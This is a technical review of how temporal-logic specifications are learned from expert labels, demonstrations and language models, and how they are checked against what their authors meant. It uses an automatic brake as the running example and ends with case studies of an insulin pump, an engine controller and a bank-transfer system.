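Roy and Huang's proof that the search finds the target relies on every label being correct. A single wrong label permanently removes the target from the version space. If an expert mislabels 5% of traces, independently of each other, the chance of at least one wrong label among 16 is 56%.

The user gets no warning when this happens. Each trace separates two formulas that both fit all the earlier labels, and one of them always fits the new label too. So the version space never becomes empty at this stage, and the program finishes normally with a wrong formula.

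Asking for each label three times and taking the majority would lower the 56% to about 11%, but it would take 48 labels and help only with slips, because an engineer who misreads a diagram will probably misread it the same way each time.

Some labels would also contradict the intended formula for good reason. When a child steps out too close to the car, a run can meet the 1.1-second deadline and still end in a collision. An engineer who watches the recording may well reject the run, even though it satisfies the formula. A learning program can't tell whether a rejected run broke the formula or the engineer objected to something else, so someone needs to ask the engineer why they rejected it.

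### What 300 tests without an error prove

After the search, the program can test its formula on fresh random traces. The formula's error rate is the share of traces on which it and the expert disagree. If this rate were 1% or more, the chance of no disagreement on 300 independent traces would be at most $0.99^{300} = 4.9\%$. So 300 tests without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

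Roy and Huang prove a slightly looser bound that is easier to calculate. If $P$ tests find no disagreement, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the error rate is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{P}.$$

It follows from the fact that $(1-\varepsilon)^P$ is never larger than $e^{-\varepsilon P}$. At 95% confidence, the two calculations give almost the same result for any useful number of tests:

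| Tests without an error | Exact calculation | Roy and Huang's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 60 | 4.87% | 4.99% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 0.999% |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |

The formula must be final before the tests begin. If a test reveals an error and the program changes the formula, the new formula needs a new set of tests.

A formula with an error rate below 1% can still be useless if the runs that matter are rarer than that. Suppose the car brakes too late on one drive in 10,000. A formula that every trace satisfies disagrees with the engineer only on those drives, so it passes 300 random tests with a probability of 97%. The certificate would be correct, since the formula's error rate is only 0.01%, but the formula would not rule out any behaviour.

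Something similar happened in the experiments with another version of the search, which considered only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them produced a trace to ask about. It often stopped too early. For arbitrary sequences, it returned 44 wrong formulas, and 60 random tests exposed all of them. In the environments, it returned 135 wrong formulas, and 300 random tests exposed only 21. The other 114 disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs.

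Comparing all rivals avoided these errors but required two to four more labels per run in the environments. A trace built to separate two formulas is useful no matter how rarely it would occur by chance. With random testing, an expert who judged a trace every ten seconds would have to work for more than four years to show that the error rate is below one in a million. Drawing the random tests from difficult cases, such as drives with a pedestrian and a faulty sensor, can make them more useful, but the guarantee then covers only that mixture of cases.

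### Letting the expert write part of the formula

The search becomes easier if someone supplies the parts of the formula they are sure of. In *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic*, Lutz, Neider and Roy (2022) let an engineer write a formula with gaps, such as $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow\ ?)$, and give examples of acceptable and unacceptable runs. A program then fills the gaps so that the formula fits the examples. According to *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of learning LTL formulas, such partial formulas let users add their domain knowledge. In a related method, described in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024), the user sets conditions on the formula's structure, because examples alone give too little control over the result.

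Lutz and colleagues removed parts of formulas from Matthew Dwyer's study of specification patterns and checked how often their program restored the original. With one operator missing, their best algorithm succeeded in 97.9% of 1,196 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only four operators apply to one formula and only three join two. With about half or more of the formula missing, the algorithm succeeded in 54.9% of cases and reached its 20-minute limit in 289.

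A gap in the wrong place can make the task impossible, as their introductory example unintentionally shows. The sketch is $G\,(p \rightarrow\ ?)$, where $p$ is a request. The acceptable run alternates between requests and responses, and the unacceptable run contains only responses. But no formula in the gap can make the sketch reject a run without requests, because "if there is a request, then ..." holds vacuously at every moment. Similarly, an engineer who starts from $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow\ ?)$ can't forbid needless braking on an empty road, however many examples of it they reject. The program can at least detect that no solution exists.

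A sketch is written in logic, so few domain experts could write one alone. A formal-methods specialist could write the sketch and leave the examples to the expert. Chechik and colleagues report that Daniel Neider presented sketching methods for several other logics, including STL, at the September 2025 seminar.

### Fitting the numbers

For measured quantities, the outline is often clear and only the numbers are missing. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, mentions methods that learn whole STL formulas from examples and methods that learn only the thresholds. For the brake, a template with two missing numbers is

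$$G\,(\text{distance} \le c \rightarrow F_{[0,\tau]}\ \text{brake}).$$

Suppose $c$ is fixed at 30 m. An engineer accepts recordings in which the brake command came after 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 seconds, and rejects delays of 1.3 and 1.6 seconds. If the deadline $\tau$ is set in tenths of a second, it can be 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, and at most two more labels will determine which is right. If nobody can supply those labels, someone has to choose a value. Choosing 1.1 makes sense if a deadline that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax, but most brake engineers would choose 1.0, the strictest.

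The labels may also conflict. After a delay of 0.8 seconds, a car at 50 km/h stops in time on a dry road but hits the pedestrian on a wet one. If the engineer accepts the first run and rejects the second, no value of $\tau$ fits both, because the template has no term for the state of the road. Such a conflict is useful because the engineer can tell from it that something is missing. If all the recordings come from dry days, there will be no conflict, and the program will return a deadline too long for wet roads.

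An expert who sees only video may not notice the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 seconds either. When a deadline must be this precise, it is likely to be more accurate to ask the expert how far from the pedestrian the car should stop, and calculate the deadline from that distance, than to ask for more labels.

An algorithm can also learn STL formulas without a template by asking questions. Roy and Huang describe earlier work by Alexis Linard and Jana Tůmová that used both membership and equivalence queries. To answer an equivalence query, somebody has to be able to judge the proposed formula.

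### Learning from demonstrations

Experts often find it easier to demonstrate what they want than to judge a series of traces. But demonstrations usually show only acceptable behaviour, which can't rule out a formula that is too weak. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trace in which $p$ is true at all three moments. This trace fits "always $p$", "eventually $p$" and "$p$ for the first three moments". Many learning programs choose the simplest formula that fits, which may not be the one the expert meant.

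Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, point out that users get confused when asked to show how not to do a task. Their tool, LtlTalk, instead generates unacceptable examples from the user's demonstration, on the assumption that every step in it is necessary. If the user guides a robot to a tile and has it pick up a red item, then stopping earlier or leaving out any action counts as failure.

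In Gavran and colleagues' main example, the user types "take one red item from (7,4)" and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk generates four candidates: pick up one red item there, pick up one item of any colour, pick up every red item, or cross a wet tile before picking up every red item. It then shows the robot picking up a green item, which the user rejects, and the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile, which the user accepts. These two labels leave only the first candidate. Gavran and colleagues report that most of their ten test tasks took one demonstration, fewer than four questions and less than 20 seconds.

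LtlTalk relies heavily on the assumption that nothing in a demonstration is superfluous. When the researchers no longer treated shortened demonstrations as failures, it reliably found the right formula for only two of the ten tasks. The assumption suits errands with a clear end, which are the only tasks LtlTalk can learn, but not a requirement that has to hold throughout a drive. A careful driver who demonstrates braking also checks the mirror and perhaps slows down early, and neither is part of the requirement. LtlTalk also keeps only a few candidate formulas, so if the correct one isn't among them, no answer can recover it.

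Explanations can make up for missing examples. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) infers an STL formula from a description, a few demonstrations and the user's answers to questions. Gupta and colleagues give GPT-4 the demonstrations and an English explanation, and ask for several formulas. Their tool, Janaka, scores how well each formula fits the demonstrations. If none fits well enough, Janaka removes parts of the best ones and fills the gaps using a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions.

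In one example, the explanation is that a user who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or the session expires. GPT-4 began its formula with "eventually", which makes it far too weak. Janaka replaced this with "always" and added a second "always" inside the formula, so the condition applies forever after the first login, not just until the user logs out. Janaka produced better formulas than GPT-4 alone in 12 of 17 case studies. Adding demonstrations to the explanation improved GPT-4's own answers in 10 cases, made no difference in 3, and presumably made them worse in the other 4.

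A language model can take over the labelling. In *L*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025) learn automata (diagrams of states and transitions) from demonstrations and text. They need fewer demonstrations with the text than without it. In *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, which describes the same algorithm, a language model answers the membership queries. This saves the expert's time, but the labels are then only as good as the model's knowledge of the domain, which the expert was meant to supply.

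Recordings can be wrong even when the expert's judgement is right, because a sensor may fail for a moment or some data may be lost. Rômulo Meira-Góes presented a method for such cases at the seminar that Chechik and colleagues document. For each recorded trace, the program considers all traces that differ from it in a few entries and requires the formula to fit at least one of them. For a two-second recording with three propositions and ten entries per second, 61 traces differ in at most one entry and 1,831 in at most two. Meira-Góes reported that the learned formulas came closer to the true ones than those of existing methods, though the published summary gives no figures. This leniency is dangerous for a brake, because if the brake command really did drop out for a tenth of a second, the program may treat the lapse as a recording error.

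### Can a label convey a tolerance?

An engineer might accept a run in which the brake command lapses once for a tenth of a second, but reject a run with ten such lapses. These labels show that some lapses are tolerable, but not whether the limit is one, nine or something in between. The number of lapses may not matter at all. If the ten lapses came back to back, the engineer may have objected to a full second without braking.

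Two formulas that fit both labels are

$$G\,(\text{lapse} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{lapse}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\,(\text{lapse} \rightarrow X\,G\,\neg\text{lapse}).$$

The left formula forbids two lapses in a row, and the right one forbids a second lapse at any time. A program designed to favour small formulas would choose the left one because it is smaller, even though it allows a brake command that lapses every other tenth of a second. Roy and Huang's method would catch this by having the expert judge a run with two separate lapses.

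Larger limits are harder to learn because LTL has no counter. Written this way, a formula that allows at most $m$ lapses has size $4m + 2$, so one lapse gives size 6, two give size 10 and nine give size 38. Roy and Huang's largest target had size 7. If the engineer would tolerate four lapses, the program can't find the formula for that limit, but it may well find another that happens to fit the labels.

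A specialist can get round this by recording the number of lapses as a measured quantity and using the template $G\,(\text{lapses} \le k)$. If the engineer accepts one lapse and rejects ten, nine values of $k$ remain, and the specialist can find the right one with at most four well-chosen questions. But the specialist must first ask the engineer whether the number of lapses is what matters.

An expert who labels single runs cannot express how often a failure may happen. An engineer who sees the car hit a pedestrian will reject the run, even if they would approve a car that does this once in a million encounters. From such labels a program can only learn "never hit a pedestrian", a requirement that no real detector meets. If the engineer accepted the run because such failures are rare, the learned formula would permit a collision on every drive.

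To convey a rate, the expert would have to judge a whole set of runs, for instance by saying whether three late stops in 10,000 encounters are acceptable. Labels can help define what counts as a late stop, but setting the permitted rate means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which a brake engineer can't do alone.

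## Checking that the specification says what its author meant

Whether the brake engineers get their formula from FRET, a language model or labelled test drives, someone has to check that it means what they intended before anyone tries to prove that the car satisfies it. Experiments suggest that people are bad at checking this by reading the formula, even when they know the logic.

### How well people read formulas

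In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules written in signal temporal logic. The rules limited how a blue team could move on a grid in a game of capture the flag. Blue wins by bringing a flag home without running into a red agent, and the red agents never move. For each of 30 cases, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, no plan can obey the rules, or some plan obeys the rules and loses. They practised first, with feedback, and earned more for more correct answers.

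Participants got 13.6 of the 30 right on average, or 45%. Random guessing would give 33%. The rules were valid in half of the 60 cases that the researchers drew from, so always answering "valid" would have scored 50% on average.

Participants were too willing to approve. Their answers were mostly right when the rules were valid but mostly wrong when the rules allowed Blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped as soon as they found one winning plan. Someone who checks the braking requirement this way will imagine a pedestrian appearing and the car braking, see that the formula allows it, and approve. They will miss that the formula also allows the brake command that flickers on once a second, because they are only looking for a run that goes well.

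Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. The 13 participants who knew the field were also overconfident. They felt very sure of their answers, and were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

Each set of rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text but did not do significantly better with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder either, although all the rules were short compared with those for a real robot.

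The task required more than reading, because participants had to work out every plan that the rules allowed in a game they had only just learned. A brake engineer knows cars far better than the participants knew the game, but knowledge of the subject can also mislead. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) tested whether people make the same errors with the formal notation Z as with everyday language, and the results suggest that a specification's subject matter affects how people reason about it. According to Siu and colleagues, even trained computer scientists used informal rules of thumb when a specification referred to something in the real world. An engineer who knows that brakes stay on until the car stops may well assume that a formula requires this when it doesn't.

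Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. In a search of papers from 2012 to 2022, Siu and colleagues found 25 that made such claims. Three cited social-science research, and none had tested its claim on anyone but its authors. Engineers seem to be less optimistic. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), carried out at Bosch, found that 44% of participants called formal notation hard to understand and 34% called it easy. Of the 11 experts, five leaned towards hard and three towards easy.

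### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors. They gave LTL questions to students in three successive years of a logic course (90, 57 and 11 students) and to 29 researchers who had worked with or studied LTL. When translating English sentences into LTL, the last two student groups got 47% of the formulas wrong and the researchers got 28% wrong. Students and researchers both did better at translating LTL into English, with about 24% of the students' translations and 15% of the researchers' wrong.

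Their questions were about coloured lights and a locomotive. The table applies the same misreadings to the brake.

| Formula | Common misreading | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{near} \rightarrow F\ \text{brake}$ | Whenever a pedestrian is near, the command follows | The command follows if a pedestrian is near at the first moment |
| $\text{brake}\ U\ \text{clear}$ | The command stays on while the road isn't clear, possibly forever | The road must become clear, with the command on until then |
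| $\text{brake}\ U\ \text{clear}$ | The command must go off when the road clears | The command may stay on afterwards |
| $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow \text{brake})$ | The command comes on one step after the pedestrian appears | The command is on in the same step |
| $F\,(\text{brake} \wedge X\,G\,\neg\text{brake})$ | The command is on for exactly one step | The command comes on at least once and at some point goes off for good |

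The misreading in the top row is especially worrying when a language model has written the formula, because models sometimes leave out the outer "always". This is also the most common mistake people make when writing formulas. People reading formulas tend to add an "always" that isn't there, as four of the 29 researchers did with a single formula of this kind. A reviewer may therefore read a model's faulty formula as the correct one.

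Rewriting a formula can make it easier to read. For example, `!(near & !clear)` means the same as `!near | clear`, which has one fewer negation. According to Chechik and colleagues, Maoz and Shevrin used the results of their experiment on 59 Boolean formulas to write a program that replaces a formula with a more readable equivalent. A follow-up experiment with 57 participants provided strong evidence that these replacements improve comprehension.

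Other researchers have confirmed that negations cause trouble. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (2024) describes an experiment in which 205 professional developers generally took longer over expressions with more negations and found double negations especially difficult. The best way to rewrite an expression is not always obvious. Developers needed slightly more time for "not (a or b)" than for "not a and not b", but showed no difference between "not (a and b)" and "not a or not b".

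Both experiments concern formulas without temporal operators. Maoz, at Tel Aviv University, is studying which aids make LTL formulas easier to understand, using nine questions about such formulas. He is recruiting people who already know some LTL, so the results will not directly apply to domain experts. Making a wrong formula more readable does not correct it, so other checks are necessary.

### Checks that a program can run without the expert

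Thorough checking is a lot of work. At the September 2025 seminar on specification engineering, Pamela Zave reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of network architecture serves only to validate it. Some checks need no human judgement unless they find a problem.

With the simplest, a program looks for one trace that satisfies the formula and another that violates it. This exposes contradictions and tautologies but little else. Greenman and colleagues report that people often wrote a formula like

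$$(G\ \text{brake})\ U\ \neg\text{brake}$$

about a red light. They describe it as unsatisfiable, but a trace with the command off at the first moment satisfies it, because the event that "until" waits for may come immediately. The formula just means that the command is off at the start. It therefore passes the check, although nobody would write it to say that.

Vacuous satisfaction depends on the system or the recordings as well as the formula, so the check for it comes after verification. A program replaces part of the formula with something impossible and verifies the result. If it replaces "the brake command comes on within 1.1 seconds" with "false", the braking requirement becomes

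$$G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow \text{false}), \quad \text{which means} \quad G\,\neg\text{near}.$$

If a set of test drives also satisfies this formula, no pedestrian ever came near, and the drives provide no evidence about braking. The check can reveal a misspelt proposition that is never true, or a model of the road that contains no people. But a single pedestrian is enough to pass it. If *near* describes what the detector reports instead of who is actually near the car, the drives pass once the detector reports one pedestrian, even if it misses the next ten.

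### Two requirements that conflict

A requirement can pass both checks and still be impossible to combine with another. Suppose the brake engineers add the rule that the car must never brake without a pedestrian, which cancels the 1.1-second allowance:

$$G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G\,(\neg\text{near} \rightarrow \neg\text{brake}).$$

The controller takes 0.2 seconds to react, and a pedestrian is near for only 0.1 seconds.

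| Time since the pedestrian appeared | Is anyone near? | Braking requirement | New requirement | Can the controller have reacted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Yes | Command due by 1.1 s | Command allowed | No |
| 0.1 s | No | Command still due | Command forbidden | No |
| 0.2 s | No | Command still due | Command forbidden | Yes |
| 1.1 s | No | Last chance | Command forbidden | Yes |

The car can satisfy both requirements only if the command is on at 0.0 seconds, before the controller can have reacted. A controller that happened to brake at that moment would also brake on a drive that is identical except that nobody appears, because it has the same information on both drives until 0.2 seconds have passed. The new requirement forbids braking on that empty road.

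Searching for a trace that satisfies both formulas doesn't reveal the conflict, because such a trace exists, with the command on at exactly 0.0 seconds and off at every other moment. To find the conflict, a program has to check realizability, which means looking for a controller that can satisfy the requirements whatever the pedestrians do. FRET checks for conflicts between sentences in this way. But a realizability check also misses the conflict if it allows the controller to react instantly, so the engineers have to include the 0.2-second delay among the assumptions.

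To repair the conflict, the engineers have to relax the new requirement, for example by forbidding the command only if nobody has been near during the last 0.2 seconds. A controller that switches the command on and off 0.2 seconds after each change in *near* then satisfies both requirements. If the command must also stay on for 2 seconds, the period in the relaxed requirement has to be 2.2 seconds. Excusing the car from braking for people who are near only briefly would not repair the conflict. The controller's information is always 0.2 seconds old, so whenever it issues the command, the pedestrian may just have left. A program can check these repairs, but people who know drivers have to judge whether so much needless braking is tolerable.

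Conflicts are harder to understand when there are 100 requirements. A program can search for an unrealizable core, a small group of requirements that conflict among themselves. However, Chechik and colleagues report Maoz's complaint that very little research has examined how usable these cores are. A realizability check also can't detect a missing requirement. For example, before the engineers thought of needless braking, their one requirement was consistent, even though a car that braked constantly would have satisfied it.

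### Showing the expert what the formula allows

Domain experts can contribute more when they judge traces. Engineers can write down a few acceptable and unacceptable runs, and a program can check that the acceptable ones satisfy the formula and the unacceptable ones violate it. Krishnamurthi and Nelson, in *The Human in Formal Methods*, recommend writing such examples before the specification, to make sure the author understands the problem. Writing the examples first also prevents the formula from influencing them. Someone who has just written $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake})$ will probably think of a car that brakes after 0.8 seconds and one that brakes after 1.3, and the formula handles both correctly, so neither example would reveal a mistake.

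A program can find less obvious examples by making small changes to the formula. For each change, it looks for a trace that satisfies one version of the formula but not the other, and the expert judges whether that trace should satisfy the specification. Some methods that learn a formula from labelled traces choose their questions in a similar way, but here the purpose is to test a formula that already exists.

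| Change to the braking requirement | Trace on which the formulas disagree | Original formula | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the outer "always" | A pedestrian comes near after 20 s, and the command never comes on | Violated | Unacceptable |
| Extend the deadline to 2 s | The command comes on after 1.5 s | Violated | Unacceptable |
| Require the command immediately | The command comes on after 0.8 s and stays on | Satisfied | Acceptable |
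| Require the command to stay on for 2 s | While a pedestrian stays near, the command comes on for 0.1 s once a second | Satisfied | Unacceptable |
| Forbid the command when nobody is near | The command comes on in an empty street | Satisfied | Unacceptable |

The engineer agrees with the original formula on the first three traces, which is evidence that the parts they test are right. The last two show that the formula lacks a hold time and a limit on needless braking. The engineer finds both faults without reading a formula or having thought of them beforehand.

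The changed formulas can use only propositions from the glossary. If the glossary has no term for a wet road, no small change will produce a trace that shows whether the road is wet. The program also needs a suitable list of changes. If the list contained only different deadlines and missing operators, the engineer would never have to judge the flickering command.

This kind of check may also reduce the bias towards approval. After their experiment, Siu and colleagues suggested asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, and showing example runs alongside the specification. They did not test these suggestions. Krishnamurthi and Nelson similarly propose showing students concrete examples of how their specification differs from the teacher's. In industry there is no teacher's specification, but changed versions of the formula can take its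 place.

The choice of traces matters. Krishnamurthi and Nelson report from experiments with students that showing the smallest possible example does not necessarily help people understand a system. Other experiments suggested that a little additional information helps. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, argue that negative information is valuable, which for the brake would include runs that the formula rules out.

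People may also need help seeing why a trace violates a formula. A trace of a 20-minute drive at ten entries a second has 12,000 entries, and most don't affect the verdict. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of entries that guarantees the verdict whatever the rest of the trace contains. A contrastive explanation is a set of entries that could be changed to reverse the verdict.

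Suppose a pedestrian is near for a single step and the brake command never comes on. An abductive explanation of the violation is that *near* is true at that step and *brake* is false at that step and the next 11. These 13 facts are enough to violate the requirement, whatever happens in the rest of the drive. There are several contrastive explanations, because the requirement would have held if nobody had been near at that step or if the command had been on at any of the 12 steps. An engineer could get the same information as a sentence: "The pedestrian appeared at 20.0 seconds, and the command had still not come on at 21.1."

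Some evidence suggests that counterexamples alone do little to help people correct a formula. Alloy4Fun is a web tool that teaches the specification language Alloy. Students formalise a requirement written in English, and if they get it wrong, the tool draws a counterexample as a hint. Alcino Cunha and colleagues had heard of students who struggled to understand these hints, so they compared several kinds in a large user study. Chechik and colleagues report that only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved the students' immediate performance, and that no kind of hint affected how much they retained.

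The students had to work out from a picture what was wrong with a formula, whereas a brake engineer only has to say whether a run is acceptable. The study is therefore weak evidence against showing traces to domain experts. It does suggest that a specialist who receives the engineer's verdicts will also want to know which part of the formula caused the disagreement.

### Turning the formula back into words and pictures

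Experts can also read an English version of the formula and compare it with the original requirement. A program that translates by fixed rules produces clumsy but faithful English. For $\text{near} \rightarrow F\ \text{brake}$ it might produce "If a pedestrian is near at the first moment of the run, the brake command is on then or later". An attentive engineer would object to "at the first moment". The check depends on the reader noticing such details, and Siu's participants did no better with English text than with formulas.

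Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini, in *Towards Explainable Formal Methods*, trained a neural network to translate formulas into English, hoping for more readable sentences. They wrote English versions of 54 simple formulas and made 12,192 pairs from them by changing the letters that stand for propositions. On the pairs kept for testing, the network scored 93.5% on BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference.

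Some of the translations were still wrong. In one, the network introduced a proposition *u* that wasn't in the formula, possibly because it confused the operator U with a letter. The sentence scored 94% anyway, because nearly every word matched. The network also translated only the first half of $(c\ U\ q) \wedge (o\ U\ q)$. If the two halves were separate conditions on a brake, an expert would approve the sentence without knowing that the second condition existed.

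Cherukuri and colleagues checked the low-scoring translations by hand for this reason, and planned experiments with students to test whether the English helps people spot wrong formulas. A modern language model would probably make fewer such mistakes and write better English. But fluent English can hide an error, especially if the prompt also includes the original requirement and the model paraphrases that instead of the formula. It is safer to give the model only the formula and the glossary.

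A timeline avoids some of the difficulties of wording. The tool ltl2timeline turns an LTL formula into a picture of what must hold when. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that developers use it to cross-check the result. If a formula lacks the outer "always", the picture should show a single obligation at the start of the run, which looks different from a recurring one.

Omissions are harder to see because the reader has to notice that something is absent. For example, if a formula lets the driver override the brake when nobody is near but requires nothing when somebody is, its timeline shows no obligation in the second case, which is the one that matters. Newcomb and Ochoa did not test the tool with developers, so its value for this purpose is still a reasonable guess.

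### Explanations from the model that wrote the formula

Newcomb and Ochoa also had each model explain its formula in one or two paragraphs, matching phrases of the requirement to parts of the logic, so that developers without training in logic could check the translation. They found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas, but they could read LTL and compare each explanation with the formula, while a domain expert would have to rely on the explanation alone.

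Suppose a model translates "the driver can override the brake except when a pedestrian is near" into the faulty formula that imposes nothing when somebody is near:

$$G\,(\neg\text{near} \rightarrow \text{override allowed}).$$

The model's explanation might be that the driver can override the brake unless somebody is near, in which case the automatic brake has priority. The engineer would approve this explanation because it describes the behavior they want, but the formula doesn't guarantee that behavior. The explanation and the formula both rest on the mistake of treating permission in one case as a prohibition in the other.

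Across all their requirements, Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 logic errors that could make a formula true even when the requirement was violated, and 32 errors in which part of the requirement was missing. They don't report how often the accompanying explanation contained the same error. They conclude that an explanation may not be enough for a non-expert, and that people should check formulas with "if ... then" by hand.

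The explanations are better evidence of how the model interpreted the sentence. If an explanation shows that the model took "near" to include people on the pavement, the engineer can correct that assumption before anyone looks at the logic. Checking whether the formula matches the interpretation requires a method that starts from the formula, such as translation by fixed rules or a set of traces.

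### Should a language model judge the result?

Chechik and colleagues report that one working group at the September 2025 seminar saw connecting informal and formal descriptions as the main strength of language models in specification work. Models can offer several readings of an ambiguous requirement, translate between specification languages, produce test cases and explain complicated documents. The group strongly rejected using them for verification, and wanted people to do the validation and choose between candidates.

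Its members worried about bias when the same model writes both the program and the specification. For example, the assumption that a brake command may be brief may lead to both a controller whose brake command flickers and a specification that permits flickering, so verification will succeed. Greenman and colleagues note that when people make the same mistake in the system and the formula, no counterexample appears. The group therefore wanted several different models to write specifications that people could compare.

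There is a strong case against using a language model for verification, because reliable programs already exist for checking a system against a formula. That argument doesn't apply to validation, because no program can look up what the engineers meant. A second working group, on specification for and with AI, listed using language models as judges as a promising approach for tasks where there is no conventional way to establish the right answer.

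A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful when people are as unreliable as those in Siu's experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 200 formulas are wrong, and a second model flags 30 of them along with 15 correct ones. If specialists review the 45 flagged formulas and correct the wrong ones, 20 wrong formulas remain among the 155 that the model didn't flag. That is 13%, compared with 25% of the original 200. The improvement is worth 45 reviews, but 13% is still far too high for a brake, so nobody should assume that an unflagged formula is correct.

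The benefit shrinks if the judge makes the same mistakes as the translator. Using a model from another developer may help, but two models trained on much the same text can still make the same mistakes.

A model's objections are easier to trust if each one must come with a trace. To show that a formula is too weak, the model would describe a run that the formula allows but the requirement should forbid, such as a drive on which the driver overrides the brake with a pedestrian 10 m ahead. A conventional program can check whether the formula allows this run, and the engineer can decide whether the run is acceptable. If the model is wrong about either point, the engineer loses a minute or two. Both groups would probably accept this role, because the model only generates an example and people judge it.

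## Results from projects in medicine, nuclear power, transport and software

Most experiments on formal specification use short requirements and last an hour or two. Engineers and researchers have also spent months specifying larger systems, including an insulin pump and an aircraft engine controller. Their accounts show what the work involves but are weak evidence of how effective it is, because hardly anyone compared different approaches.

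### Who wrote the formulas

*From Textual to Formal Requirements* (Martins, 2024) describes how a pump engineer and a specialist together specified a low-cost insulin pump that a Brazilian company is developing, over three months. The engineer had more than 20 years' experience of software and requirements, and had worked on insulin pumps for five years. The specialist had used Spectra, the formal language they chose, for more than eight years but did not know the pump's requirements.

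A Spectra specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. In reactive synthesis, software tries to build a controller from the specification that keeps the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.

The engineer had never used Spectra, and studied its user guide for seven hours before writing anything in it. Over the whole project, the engineer spent 37 hours learning, 14 of them under the specialist's supervision. Writing the requirements took 8.5 hours in ordinary language and 12.4 hours in Spectra, which is 45% longer. The rules for checking the insulin reservoir took less than half as long in Spectra as in ordinary language. However, the pair wrote the ordinary-language version first, so they had already made many of the decisions when they started on the Spectra version.

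Martins concludes that people with a background in software engineering can learn Spectra quickly. The engineer who learned it was probably Martins, so this may be a self-assessment. A nurse or doctor who knows pumps equally well would start with much less software engineering background.

Farrell and colleagues carried out four projects with FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. Researchers wrote all the FRETish in these projects.

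| System | Where the requirements came from | FRETish requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 14 English requirements and 20 test cases from an aerospace company | 42 |
| Lung ventilator | A document published as a case study for a conference | 121 |
| Inspection rover | The researchers' own analysis of hazards | 28 |
| Robotic arm for grasping old rocket stages in space | The researchers' analysis of a nearly finished system | 20 |

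Only the engine project is clear about how domain experts took part. According to *FRETting about Requirements*, the company's scientists met the researchers for an hour a month over 10 months, with extra meetings when necessary. They explained what the English requirements meant and reviewed the FRETish. They already knew other formal tools, so the project does not show how engineers without that knowledge would have managed.

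Farrell and colleagues did not develop FRET, so their good opinion of it is more credible than its developers' would be. The evidence on Spectra is less independent because Shahar Maoz, one of its creators, supported the insulin pump study, which took place at his university.

### What writing them brought to light

The specialist reviewed the pump's requirements before the pair formalised them. Most of the specialist's questions were about terms such as "basal infusion" (the continuous supply of insulin) and "bolus" (an extra dose that the user orders), so the pair added a glossary. The specialist's role was much like the one Daniel Berry recommends for a "smart ignoramus".

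Despite this review, they had to change seven of the ten main requirements while writing the Spectra version. Martins counts 16 changes, although the published list has 17. The original text left out that the continuous infusion stops when the user confirms a bolus and restarts afterwards. It also left out the rule that the pump must deliver a small dose each time the calculated interval has passed, which is the pump's main function. Another change added a rule against delivering insulin while the pump is moving the plunger back to its starting position. Some of the other changes only simplified a sentence or removed an unnecessary step.

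In the engine project, turning the English requirements into propositions revealed vague phrases. In English, the controller had to meet its "control objectives" when sensors were faulty. The first FRETish version treated *sensorfaults* and *controlObjectives* only as true or false. The company's test cases showed that a faulty sensor was one whose reading was missing or deviated by up to $R$% from its normal value. In the meetings, the researchers learned that there were exactly three control objectives: how quickly the engine settles after a change, how far it overshoots, and how much error remains.

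The discussions also revealed a condition missing from the English version. The controller must respond when the difference between the desired and observed values exceeds a bound $E$, and continue until it falls below another bound, $e$.

Neither project had a comparison group. The engine researchers might have found the same omissions by discussing the test cases without FRET, and a second review of the pump's text might have found some of its problems. Martins proposes experiments comparing formalisation with ordinary reviews.

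The pump specification also leaves out the user interface and covers only the rules for internal control. This is a large omission because the user sets 24 hourly doses by hand, and a confusing screen can lead to a wrong dose even if the controller is correct. The pair had no systematic way to check that the Spectra text meant the same as the original, so they relied on their own judgement.

### A bank specified in English and light mathematics

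In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) of IBM Research proposes that people read and write English with some mathematical symbols and leave formal notation to the AI. Farchi specified bank transfers this way. ChatGPT reviewed the text for ambiguities, drafted a proof and wrote the program, which Farchi deliberately did not read. No bank took part in the project. The requirements came from a published document for a mobile banking app, and the program simulates three customers with six accounts.

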